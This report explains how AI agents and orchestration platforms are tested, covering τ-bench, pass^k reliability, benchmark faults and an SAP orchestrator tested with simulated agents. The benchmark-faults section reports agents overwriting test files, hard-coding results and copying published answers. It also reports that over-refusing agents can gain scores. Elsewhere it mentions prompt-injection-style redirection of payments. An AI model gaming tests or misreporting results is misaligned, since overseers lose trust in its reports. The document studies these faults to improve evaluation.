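# Testing AI agents and the platforms that coordinate them, from design to operation, and the public money behind it

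## AI agents, orchestration platforms and the stages at which they are tested

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. It works in several steps, using tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. After each action, the model receives the result and decides what to do next. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) use essentially this definition in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*. They hold that developers have to get the whole system right, including its programs, settings and connections, and not only the model. Their survey covers 355 papers on how to build, test and maintain such systems. The field is very young, as 326 of these papers date from 2025 or 2026.

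### A travel request and three agents

For example, a traveller who needs to be in Lisbon from 12 to 15 March might ask for a flight and a hotel for under £500. A component called the orchestrator splits the request into subtasks, assigns them to three agents and combines their results.

The search agent queries flight and hotel listings. It may only read prices and timetables, and it never receives the traveller's passport number. The booking agent calls the airline's and hotel's reservation services. It may hold and cancel reservations in her name, which requires her personal details, but it has no access to her card. The payment agent can only charge the stored card, and it has to wait for her approval to charge more than £500.

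A language model alone only produces text. To charge the card, the payment agent's model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names the tool and gives the amount and recipient, which ordinary code then reads and executes. That code is part of the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) call the scaffold the harness, and they put the harness of OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent, at more than 196,000 lines of code.

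An orchestrator can be a fixed program or an agent. Ge and colleagues report that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, advises developers to write a predefined workflow when they know the subtasks in advance, and to let a model divide the task when the subtasks only become clear during the work. In Anthropic's Claude Research, a lead agent delegates searches to several subagents in parallel and merges what they find. For the Lisbon trip, a fixed order (search, book, pay) would be enough, and a tester would have only one order to check. A model that plans the order anew each time might pay before it books.

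An orchestration platform is the software a company uses to register, connect, run and monitor its agents and to set their permissions. It often sits on top of an agent framework, which *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) defines as reusable software for developing and executing agents, with support for workflows, stored state, tools and control of execution. The two overlap, but developers generally write agents with a framework and operate them on a platform.

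### How agents differ from chatbots as objects of testing

A tester can check a chatbot by reading its answers. If it gives a wrong departure time, nothing in the world has changed and the reader can ask again, but when the payment agent makes a mistake, it leaves a charge on a card. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that in 156 of them the model's decisions could send data or trigger actions outside the project. Of these projects, 143 had some form of approval or authorisation control.

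The weakness is that 152 projects had several routes to similar powers, so a control on one route might not cover another. For example, if a developer later gives the payment agent a web browser, the agent can fill in the airline's own card form and bypass the £500 rule, which is built into the payment tool. Dai and colleagues recorded only which controls the code and documents contain, so their counts show how common safeguards are but don't measure how well they work.

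Results also vary between runs, or complete attempts at a task. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so chatbots vary too, but in an agent an early difference affects the steps that follow: a search agent that happens to open another airline's page hands the booking agent a different list. One successful run therefore proves little, which is why some benchmarks report pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that general-purpose testing tools such as PyTest have no built-in way to check a sequence of actions, a side effect or an output that differs from run to run. It proposes, among other remedies, checking the distribution of results, for instance that at least 98 of 100 runs stay within the price limit.

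Longer tasks are also more likely to fail. If every step of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, a task of five steps succeeds 95% of the time and a task of fifty steps about 60%. Real steps are not independent (an agent may notice an error and retry, or may miss it and build on it), so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows how a system can fail often even when its tools rarely do. Long runs also make it hard to locate a fault. When users complained that Claude Research missed information that was easy to find, Anthropic's team could not tell whether the cause was bad queries, bad choice of sources or failing tools until it began to record what the agents did in production.

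An agent's behaviour depends on the model, the scaffold, the tools and any other agents it works with. In earlier studies that Xiong and colleagues cite, changing only the scaffold improved performance substantially. A benchmark score therefore applies to a particular combination of parts. Most benchmarks score only the end result, so they give little information about which part was responsible for it.

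Developers' own tests should fill that gap but often don't. Xiong and colleagues ran the existing tests of ten widely used agent systems and found that they executed on average 49% of all lines of code and 44% of the lines that handle the model's output. Because a test can execute a line without checking that it works correctly, they also planted artificial faults in the output-handling code, and the tests caught about a third of them. Coverage of this code varied widely. Tests of RD-Agent, a system for automated research and development, executed only 5% of it, but those of Kimi Code, a coding agent, executed 93%, so thorough testing of a scaffold is possible. When the researchers generated further tests automatically, they found 122 bugs, 69 of which developers had confirmed by the time the paper was released.

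### The difficulties developers report

Zhu and colleagues studied the layer below, the frameworks. They collected 15,822 reports that users of AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT posted on the code-sharing site GitHub between January 2023 and March 2026. Five experts sorted the reports, leaving 5,669 bug reports and 809 feature requests.

In a sample of 250 bug reports from each of four agent frameworks, 76% concerned incorrect behaviour, mainly wrong or missing results. Only 5.5% concerned crashes, compared with 51.4% in an earlier study of deep-learning frameworks, which engineers use to build neural networks. The most common cause in the agent frameworks was wrong configuration (18.9%), followed by misuse of a programming interface (13.6%), interface changes that broke existing code (12.0%), errors in storing and reloading structured data (10.6%), and model output in a format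 the software could not read (9.4%).

Most of these faults occur where components connect. In the travel system, the search agent might return a hotel price in pounds to a booking agent whose code expects euros. A pound is worth more than a euro, so the hotel looks cheaper than it is. Each agent works correctly on its own and no error message appears, but the system books a trip that exceeds the traveller's budget.

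The 76% figure is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues stress that public reports do not measure failure rates. Users may not notice a wrong price as readily as a crash, so silent failures could be even more common than the reports suggest. On the other hand, "incorrect functionality" is a very broad label, and the experts agreed less about symptoms than about anything else they classified. Still, the difference from deep-learning frameworks is large enough that it would remain even if many reports were mislabelled, so a test that checks only for crashes will miss most failures.

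Developers' feature requests were most often for more flexible ways to organise agents and workflows (18.5%), followed by help with packaging, debugging and deployment (16.8%). Better visibility of what happens inside a run accounted for 8.9%, and reliability and security for only 3.1%. Interaction among agents figured in 17.3% of the requests but in 1.1% of the bug reports. Perhaps few users were running many agents together in those years, or they may have filed a coordination failure under whichever agent produced the odd result, because Zhu and colleagues classified each bug by where it became visible rather than where it arose.

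### The lifecycle and its tests

Testers have a different question to answer at each stage of an agent system's life, and they cannot answer them all with a single method. The table shows these stages for the travel system.

| Stage | Question a test must answer | Usual method | Who normally does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Which actions may each agent take, and which need the traveller's approval? | Hazard analysis and review of the planned permissions | Product managers, software architects, security staff |
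| Build | Does each tool, memory and connection work by itself? | Component test | The developers who wrote it |
| Testing before release | Does the system book typical trips correctly, run after run? | Benchmark | Developers or outside researchers |
| Testing before release | What happens when the traveller changes her mind halfway? | Simulation, with software playing users and services | The platform's test team |
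| Testing before release | Can hidden text on a hotel's web page redirect a payment? | Adversarial test | Internal attack teams, security firms, government institutes |
| Limited trial | Which failures appear with real travellers and real money? | Field trial with few users and a spending cap | The operator, with staff on watch |
| Operation | Is any agent failing, overspending or exceeding its permissions? | Monitoring | Operations and security staff |
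| Change | Does everything that worked before still work with the new model or tool? | Regression test | Developers, before each update |
| Retirement | Do any card permissions, passport data or open reservations remain? | Check of access rights, stored data and unfinished tasks | The operator's IT and security staff |

The last column follows common practice in software companies, because Ge and colleagues classify research by problem and method, not by who runs the test. In a small firm, one person may do most of the testing.

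Work at the design stage can be quite exact. Ge and colleagues describe a method by Doshi and colleagues in which developers list the people an agent could affect, the losses those people could suffer and the behaviour that would cause them, and turn the results into rules. An agent that manages a calendar, for example, must not email unrelated private information and must notify attendees after an event changes. The equivalent rule for the payment agent would be that it must not charge before a reservation is confirmed. A program then searches a simplified model of the agent for sequences of actions that break a rule. Nobody has yet tried the method with working developers or across real workflows.

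Component tests come next and cost little. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) lists examples such as writing something to an agent's memory and reading it back, or trying to reach another user's memory. These tests suit parts that behave the same way every time, such as tools, memories and knowledge bases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) places them at the bottom of a pyramid, where tests are fast and numerous. Tests higher up are fewer and slower but give more confidence about the whole system, which could fail even if every component test passed, as in the euro and pound example.

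### What the research covers

Ge and colleagues divide the lifecycle into five stages and mention retirement only as its end point. A paper can count under several stages and make several separate contributions. The final column counts contributions with evidence from real engineering work, long-term operation or observation, or independent replication.

| Stage in the survey | Papers | Contributions | With evidence beyond the laboratory |
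|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 26 | 26 | 4 |
| Architecture and design | 127 | 135 | 11 |
| Implementation and integration | 76 | 91 | 3 |
| Testing and assurance | 215 | 264 | 10 |
| Maintenance and evolution | 49 | 54 | 9 |

Testing attracts by far the most research, but under 4% of its contributions have been near a real project. The share for maintenance is about 17%, or nine contributions, which come from only seven studies. The main collection excludes more than a thousand otherwise eligible papers that had no evidence of formal publication or acceptance. Testing also had the largest share, 68%, in a weighted sample of papers outside the collection, but that figure could be as low as 23% or as high as 88% if the doubtful classifications were wrong.

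Laboratory results need careful interpretation. ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark of web tasks, credits a run only if the agent completes the task and obeys written policies. A small gap between the overall completion rate and the rate of completion within policy may indicate a safe agent, but Ge and colleagues point out that it can equally mean that the agent never got far enough to face the policy. For example, a payment agent that always stalls at the search results makes no unauthorised charges.

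Studies of systems in use reveal other kinds of problems. Claude Research runs for a long time on each request, so an update can arrive while agents are still working. A regression test that starts every run from scratch would not have revealed this problem. Anthropic's team kept the old and new versions running side by side and moved users across gradually. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, gives a fuller example of controlled change. In five customer-support deployments, it numbers the versions of its instructions, tests them offline, releases them in steps and transfers uncertain cases to a person.

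The literature hardly covers how findings from maintenance feed back into design. Ge and colleagues recorded 172 cases in which the output of one stage fed into another, but none of the implemented or evaluated cases ran from maintenance to requirements or architecture. Developers surely do redesign systems after failures, but the published research contains no worked and tested example.

### Detection, change and cost

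The value of a test of an agent system depends on what it can detect and what it misses as the system changes. A benchmark that checks only whether a trip is in the diary will pass a system that sent the passport number to the wrong hotel. A test result holds for one combination of model, scaffold, tools and partner agents, and a supplier can replace any of them. Contracts, which are machine-checkable rules for each component, and traces, which are the recorded steps of earlier runs, are two attempts to keep old results useful.

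A component test takes a developer an afternoon. Repeated runs of a whole system incur model fees every time, adversarial tests need specialists, and a field trial puts somebody's money at risk. The company that runs the tests pays for them, but travellers, hotels and banks share the benefit, as do competitors if the methods become public. Companies therefore have a reason to test less than everyone else would like, which is the usual economic argument for public funding.

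## Repeated runs of the same task: τ-bench and the measurement of reliability

Developers usually test a complete agent before release with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a program that scores the results. Most agent benchmarks run each task once and report the share of successes. A business that uses an agent to serve customers also needs to know whether an agent that handles a request correctly once will do so again. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring this by running the same task several times and counting how often all the runs succeed. The benchmark comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Its name, pronounced "tau-bench", stands for tool, agent and user.

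### A simulated customer and a database

τ-bench has two settings, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. In both, the agent under test receives a written policy and a set of tools for reading and changing a database. The shop's database contains 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never receives. This model words its messages differently each time, so every run of a task is a slightly different conversation about the same request.

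In one shop task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Her instruction specifies that, if she can do only one, she wants whichever saves more money and wants to hear both amounts. The return saves her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. The agent therefore has to process the return, make no exchange and tell her both amounts.

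When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the two figures. The run succeeds only if both checks pass. The agent can phrase its messages in any way and look up anything along the way, and no human judge has to read the conversation. But the program doesn't check the steps the agent took. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent could break the policy by returning the bottle without asking Mei to confirm, and still pass.

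This kind of scoring only works if each task has exactly one correct outcome, and most of the manual work went into ensuring this. The researchers wrote an instruction, ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, read the conversation, removed any ambiguity and tried again. They ran each shop task more than 40 times. They note that adjusting the wording based on a single model's behavior may have biased the tasks.

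The best agent in Yao and colleagues' tests of June 2024 used OpenAI's GPT-4o. It solved 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks in an average run, but its chance of solving a shop task in all of eight runs was just under 25%. When the researchers removed the policy from the agent's instructions, its success rate fell only from 61% to 57% in the shop, but from 33% to 11% at the airline. Most of the shop tasks evidently needed little more than common sense, so a good score on them was weak evidence that an agent could follow rules.

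τ-bench also examines 40 failed shop runs. Four failures came from mistakes in the customer's instruction. Of the other 36, just over half involved wrong details or information, a quarter involved a wrong decision under the policy, and in the rest the agent handled only part of the request. In one run, the agent chose the wrong lamp and the simulated customer accepted it without checking. This failure to check is partly a weakness of the simulation, although real customers do the same.

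### Counting successes over several runs

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its runs are independent, the chance that all k runs succeed, written pass^k, is p^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k comes from research on code generation, where a developer can generate k programs, test them all and keep one that works. An airline cannot issue a refund several times and keep the best result, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k.

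Nobody knows p, so testers run the task n times and count the successes, c. The obvious estimate of pass^k is (c/n)^k, but on average it comes out too high. A better estimate considers every possible set of k runs out of the n. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, there are C(n, k) such sets. C(c, k) of them contain only successes and C(n − c, k) contain only failures. This gives, averaged over all tasks:

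pass^k = average of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = average of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Any given set of k runs has probability p^k of containing only successes. The expected share of sets with only successes is therefore also p^k, so the first estimate is right on average, and the same reasoning works for the second.

For example, if an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task, 70 of the 210 possible sets of four runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 70/210, or 0.33. The estimate of pass@4 is 1, because with only two failures any four runs must include a success. A ninth success would raise the estimate of pass^4 to 126/210, or 0.60. Ten runs of a single task therefore give a very rough estimate, and testers need to average over many tasks.

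Two agents with the same average success rate can behave quite differently. Suppose one always solves the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two, while the other solves each task in 80% of its runs. Both average 80%.

| | Always solves 8 tasks of 10 | Solves each task 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success in one run | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^4 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| pass@4 | 0.80 | 0.998 |

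An operator would usually prefer the first agent, because staff can identify the two kinds of request it gets wrong and handle those themselves, whereas the second agent might get any request wrong.

GPT-4o was somewhere in between. If it had solved every shop task with probability 0.61, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. The measured figure was more than ten times as high, so GPT-4o must have solved many tasks nearly every time and nearly always failed others.

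Newer models still differ in how consistently they succeed. On CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly the same success rate in the organisers' own runs, at 68% and 67%. But Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three runs on 58% of tasks and GPT-5.2 on 53%, a difference that a test with one run per task would not have shown.

### Later versions and current scores

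Leading models now routinely solve more than 80% of the original airline and shop tasks in one run, so these tasks no longer distinguish well between the best models. Sierra's researchers have responded with harder settings. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telephone company's helpdesk, in which the customer has tools too. For instance, the agent cannot restart a customer's phone itself and has to talk her through it. Success rates fell significantly when agents had to guide a user instead of doing everything themselves. The new version also ties the simulated customer to the state of her device, so the model playing her has less room to invent things.

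Sierra released τ³-bench in March 2026, with new tests of knowledge and speech. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the knowledge test, which is set at a bank. The agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. Some of its tools appear only in those documents, so it must read about them before it can use them. This is closer to real work than a test with a short policy that fits into the agent's instructions.

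The best agent solved 25.5% of the banking tasks in one run when the test came out, and 37.4% by May 2026, according to Barres. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, which summarises Sierra's results, attributes the May score to GPT-5.5 and gives its pass^4 as 20.6%, more than double the figure at release. More recent models score higher on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, where Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. These scores may not be strictly comparable with Sierra's, as a different organisation published them. Even so, single-run success roughly doubled in half a year, and the best agent still fails almost half the tasks.

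Speech makes the same tasks harder. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) used 278 tasks to test agents that listen and talk at the same time. GPT-5 solved 85% of the tasks in writing. Voice agents solved between 31% and 51% with clear audio, and between 26% and 38% with background noise and varied accents. Sierra traces many of these failures to the start of the call. If the agent mishears the customer's name or email address, it cannot find her account, and every later step fails. Barres reported that by May 2026 voice agents had almost caught up with text models that do not reason at length before answering. *τ-Multilingual* (2026) has since extended the speech tests to several languages.

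### Long tasks and rare failures

By the pⁿ formula for long tasks, an agent that gets each of twenty steps right 99% of the time completes 82% of its runs. The chance that four such runs all succeed is 45%. To complete 99% of its runs, the agent would need to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

But the formula ignores that agents often recover from a wrong step. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, examined the traces of agents on two scientific programming benchmarks and found failed tool calls in almost every run, including the successful ones. Agents that corrected a failed call or a missed instruction were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Recovery may be easier on easy tasks, so the correction may not account for all of that difference. Still, the finding means that a developer can improve reliability by helping an agent notice its errors as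 well as by preventing them.

Rare failures become a problem when an agent runs many times. Suppose an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were q, the chance of this would be (1 − q)^300, which is 5% when q is about 1%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, 300 clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1%. An agent with that rate would fail about 1,000 times in 100,000 runs, and a large airline's helpdesk might handle that many runs within weeks.

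As a rule of thumb, an agent that never fails in testing could still have a failure rate as high as three divided by the number of runs. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, a tester needs 30,000 runs without a failure. In 2024, each run of a shop task cost Yao and colleagues $0.61 ($0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer), so 30,000 runs would have cost about $18,000. (They gave the cost of running every task once as around $200, although 115 tasks at $0.61 come to only about $70.) The rule also holds only if the test runs resemble the requests that real customers will make, which is perhaps a larger obstacle than the cost. Repeating the same 115 tasks 30,000 times in total doesn't test the agent on any other request.

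### Has reliability kept up with capability?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tried to measure reliability separately from success. They took their approach from industries in which failures kill people. US aviation regulators, for example, aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such an error. Aviation engineers therefore also study how each part can fail and what happens when it does, and the Princeton group wanted measures that would serve a similar purpose for agents.

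They defined twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the researchers did | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times under the same conditions | How much the outcome, the kinds of actions, their order and the cost vary |
| Robustness | Reworded each instruction five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed field names and data formats | Success rate under each change, as a share of the normal success rate |
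| Predictability | Had the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task | Whether 80% confidence means 80% success, whether confidence is higher after successes than after failures, and a combined score |
| Safety | Had GPT-4o search each trace for breaches of set rules | The share of tasks without a breach, and how serious the breaches are |

The metric for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs of a task. For five runs, it equals 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. An agent that always fails a task is therefore as consistent as one that always solves it. This keeps the metric separate from the success rate, but it also means consistency alone is not enough to choose an agent.

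The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99 times and then causes a catastrophe would still have an excellent average.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the airline tasks of τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 research questions that require browsing the web and working with files. Success rates rose steadily across these releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The gains may have differed because an agent with a short list of airline tools can go wrong in fewer ways than one on the open web.

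Results differed across the individual metrics. Agents often failed tasks they had shown they could solve. They tended to choose the same kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools and altered data formats well, but some did markedly worse when the researchers only reworded the instruction. Recent models broke the safety rules far less often. The most common breach on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

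Newer models also estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but an operator who wants an agent to pass doubtful cases to a person needs its confidence to be lower on the specific tasks it is about to get wrong. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying those tasks. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

The headline finding depends partly on how the researchers built their score. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, so the two ninths of the score that these metrics make up could hardly rise. Outcome consistency had plenty of room to improve but remained low. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark. The researchers turned off random word sampling wherever the models allowed it, so agents with ordinary settings may well be less consistent than these results suggest.

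A more fundamental objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway, so reliability need not be measured separately. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that never fails, but argue that no current agent comes close. The Princeton leaderboard *τ-bench (airline, clean)* offers some support to both sides. Success and reliability do tend to rise together on these tasks. The agent with the highest success rate also has the highest overall reliability, 0.88, and the agent with the lowest reliability, 0.68, succeeds only 42% of the time. But even the most successful agent succeeds only 83% of the time.

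Agents with similar success rates can still differ widely in consistency. Every consistency figure on this leaderboard corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 26, so it appears to be the share of tasks on which all runs had the same outcome, a stricter measure than the published formula. By this measure, the agent with an 83% success rate was consistent on 20 tasks, and one with a 78.5% rate was consistent on only 13. An agent with a 32% success rate was consistent on 18, most of which it failed on every run.

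### Faulty scoring, shortcuts and the cost of runs

Repeated runs do not reveal a scoring mistake, because the mistake repeats too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated such a mistake in τ-bench with an agent that only returns empty replies. In 38% of the benchmark's original airline tasks, the customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. It scored 38%, ahead of GPT-4o's 35%. Because it passes the same tasks every time, its pass^8 is also 38%, and its consistency is perfect by the Princeton formula.

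Zhu, Jin and colleagues set out two conditions for a sound benchmark. The first is that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The second is that the scoring program reports a success if and only if the agent has completed the task. They turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven failed the first condition and seven failed the second. Some faults made agents look better than they were, and others worse.

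| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer, on programming jobs | The agent can overwrite the files that contain the tests | It can score 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench, on code for graphics chips | The tests vary the numbers in the data, but not its shape or layout in memory | Scores about 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench, on attacks against websites | The scoring program looks for a certain command in a log, without checking that the command ran | Scores 32.5 points too high |
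| OSWorld, on computer use | Websites changed after the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of 46 browser tasks | One agent's score on these tasks 28 points too low |

Other problems can be found only by reading the traces. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and used a language model to search part of the records for suspicious behaviour. In eight cases, an agent had found the answer to a task in a published copy of the benchmark or in a research paper. Other agents had hard-coded plausible results to pass the tests. In flight-booking tasks, some agents used the wrong credit card. A benchmark that scores every failure as zero gives an agent that makes this mistake the same score as one that simply gives up.

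The traces also exposed a fault in one of τ-bench's own scaffolds, which gave agents example conversations. Some of these examples were tasks from the test itself, so the agents had effectively received the answers in advance. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they had to discard the results.

Their runs cost about $40,000 altogether, a little under $2 each on average, though the price varied widely. Measuring consistency as well would have taken five times as many runs and cost about $200,000. They did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark because they expected it to cost around $20,000. Spending more did not reliably improve results, and in 21 of 36 comparisons, giving a model more time to reason left its success rate unchanged or lowered it. The project relied on money from foundations and Princeton, and on free credits from OpenAI, one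 of the companies whose models it compared.

High costs give testers a reason to run each task only once. On the group's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet share first place with 56%, costing $11 and $42 respectively, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 54%, costing $180. Each score comes from a single run of 50 tasks, which leaves a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The top eight entries, from 56% down to 48%, are therefore not clearly different in quality, although their costs differ widely. The choice of scaffold mattered much more, as o4-mini scored only 18% with a different one.

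### What a corrected benchmark can still do

Developers can repair most of these faults. Zhu, Jin and colleagues used their checklist to correct CVE-Bench, which removed 33 points of overestimation. Sierra has included many corrections from outside users in the new version of its airline, shop and telephone tasks. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton simply dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks and used the remaining 26, because other researchers had found errors in those 24, including wrong answers, contradictions with the policy and travel dates that had already passed.

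They then compared the results with those from all 50 tasks. Every agent succeeded much more often on the clean tasks. The agents' confidence also looked more justified, because on the faulty tasks they had been penalised for being sure of a correct answer. But consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so faulty tasks are unlikely to explain the low consistency in the main results.

The case for continuing to use corrected benchmarks is that most decisions are choices between agents. If two agents face the same tasks with the same tools and number of runs, many remaining faults will affect both equally and leave their order unchanged. This argument is reasonable as long as the faults do not favour one type of agent. Faults in the original airline tasks did, because an agent that refused too many requests would gain on the 38% of tasks where refusal was correct, and its score would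 not show why. A simple precaution is to publish the score of a do-nothing agent next to the others, and the checklist recommends such baselines.

Comparing agents is easier than predicting how often one will fail with real customers. Even a flawless benchmark would need far more runs and more varied requests to make that prediction. Removing bad tasks makes comparisons less precise, because with 26 tasks instead of 50, each one counts for nearly four percentage points. Repairing the tasks, as Sierra does, keeps the test the same size, but scores from before and after the repair are no longer comparable, and someone has to pay to run the older agents again.

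## An enterprise orchestrator tested with simulated agents

τ-bench tests one agent with one simulated customer. A large company may run hundreds of agents behind a single orchestrator, which has to find the right ones for each request, call them in a workable order and deal with incomplete answers. Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026), in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, tested two such orchestrators at SAP, a German company that sells business software. The orchestrators were real, but the agents they called were simulations.

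These orchestrators respond to events, such as an alert from a machine, a message from an employee or a scheduled job, and new events can arrive while earlier work is still running. The benchmark has 208 scenarios based on SAP's own workflows, with 393 events in total, and its answer key contains 1,051 calls to agents. The orchestrator can choose from fewer than 10 agents in 95 scenarios, between 20 and 80 agents in 63 scenarios, and 200 agents in the other 50.

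### Why the agents are simulated

Dhanyamraju and colleagues considered a test with hundreds of production agents too expensive and too hard to control. A production agent reads live data, so the right answer to "Is this compressor healthy?" can change overnight, and nobody could write it down in advance. A missing answer could result from a bad request by the orchestrator, an offline database or a fault in the agent. Some requests would also order parts or change somebody's pay.

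A simulated agent, or mock agent, can take the place of a real one because both communicate through the same standard, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Google created A2A, and the Linux Foundation (2025) took it on as an open project in June 2025. A year later, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reported wide adoption, although the foundation was describing its own project. The Agentic AI Foundation, A2A's home since August 2026, lists four things that the protocol standardises:

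- an agent card, which describes who an agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in
- a task, which is a unit of work with an identifier and a current state
- a message, which can contain text, files or structured data
- an artifact, which is whatever the task produced.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also sets out a principle of "opaque execution", under which agents cooperate using the abilities they declare and the information they exchange, without revealing their plans or tools. An orchestrator therefore cannot directly tell whether an agent card belongs to an elaborate system or to a single language model call.

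Each mock agent at SAP is a single model call of this kind. The model receives the agent's name and description and a private guideline for the current scenario. The guideline contains terms that identify the subject of a proper request (such as a machine number or a customer's name), keywords for the information wanted, and a stored answer. If a request identifies the subject and the agent has all the information requested, it returns the stored answer. If the subject is clear but the agent has only some of the information, it returns only the part that fits the request. Otherwise it politely declines. It must never make anything up.

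The orchestrator receives only the text of the event, while the scoring program also has the list of agents the orchestrator should call, the expected order and the facts that belong in the final answer. Because the stored answer is always available, a fact missing from the final answer usually means that the orchestrator made a mistake, and the record of the run helps to locate it.

| What the record contains | Likely source of the fault |
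|---|---|
| No call to an expected agent | Discovery of agents |
| A call that the mock declined | The wording of the request, or an earlier step that should have supplied an identifier |
| A partial answer and no second call | The check for incomplete replies |
| A full answer, but facts missing at the end | The combination of results |

The method is less exact than the table suggests. A language model decides whether a request is good enough, although Dhanyamraju and colleagues describe the mocks as deterministic. If a mock wrongly declined a request, the orchestrator would appear to be at fault.

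### One request, step by step

The benchmark tests most abilities in separate scenarios. The following case combines several of its examples to show how the steps fit together. It uses the first of the two orchestrators, DAG Plan & Execute.

A manager wants to launch a new thermal paste for semiconductor packaging. She needs a silicone-free recipe, suppliers for two raw materials, the registration of a South Korean supplier, a plan for the first batch, a prepared shop floor and a check that the mixing equipment can handle the paste. A component called the Task Manager turns this event into a task, assigns it a low, medium or high priority and puts it in a queue.

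The planner then has to discover the right agents. Its model reads a short summary of every registered agent, selects candidates, and then loads full agent cards only for those, because hundreds of full cards would be too much to reason about at once. Its instructions are to include an agent when in doubt. In this scenario, the model should select six.

Next, the planner arranges the calls in a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a plan in which arrows lead from each step to the steps that need its result and never form a loop. For example, the supplier can't be registered until another agent has found one. Ordinary code checks the plan for loops and broken references before anything runs. Steps that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. In the answer key, all six agents work one after another, which is debatable. The equipment check needs the recipe but arguably not the supplier,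 so a planner that ran the check during the supplier search would deviate from the key, though its plan may be better.

Before each call, a smaller model uses the task description and the results so far to write the message to the agent. The mock recipe agent looks for terms such as "thermal paste", "silicone-free" and "boron nitride" and then returns its stored recipe. Later agents may need an identifier that only an earlier one can provide, so they decline if called in the wrong order.

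Suppose the orchestrator now asks the asset-health agent whether the equipment will survive two weeks of continuous production. Under its guideline, the mock reports only the current condition on the first call. After every reply, the smaller model decides whether to continue, retry with an amended message or interrupt the plan. Here it should detect that the forecast is missing and retry with a specific request for it. The second call then returns the probability of a failure.

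Meanwhile, a sensor reports a problem with one of the mixers, and shortly afterwards a maintenance request for the same mixer arrives. The Task Manager should merge the two events into one task. Otherwise the agents would investigate the same fault twice, and the second investigation would start without the findings of the first.

Then the main air compressor breaks down, and the nitrogen supply will fail within 18 minutes. The event has no label that marks it as urgent, so the Task Manager's model has to work this out from the text. It can switch to the compressor only at set stopping points, and never while an agent is still answering. The task with the highest score goes first:

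score = base × (1 + waiting bonus) + progress bonus

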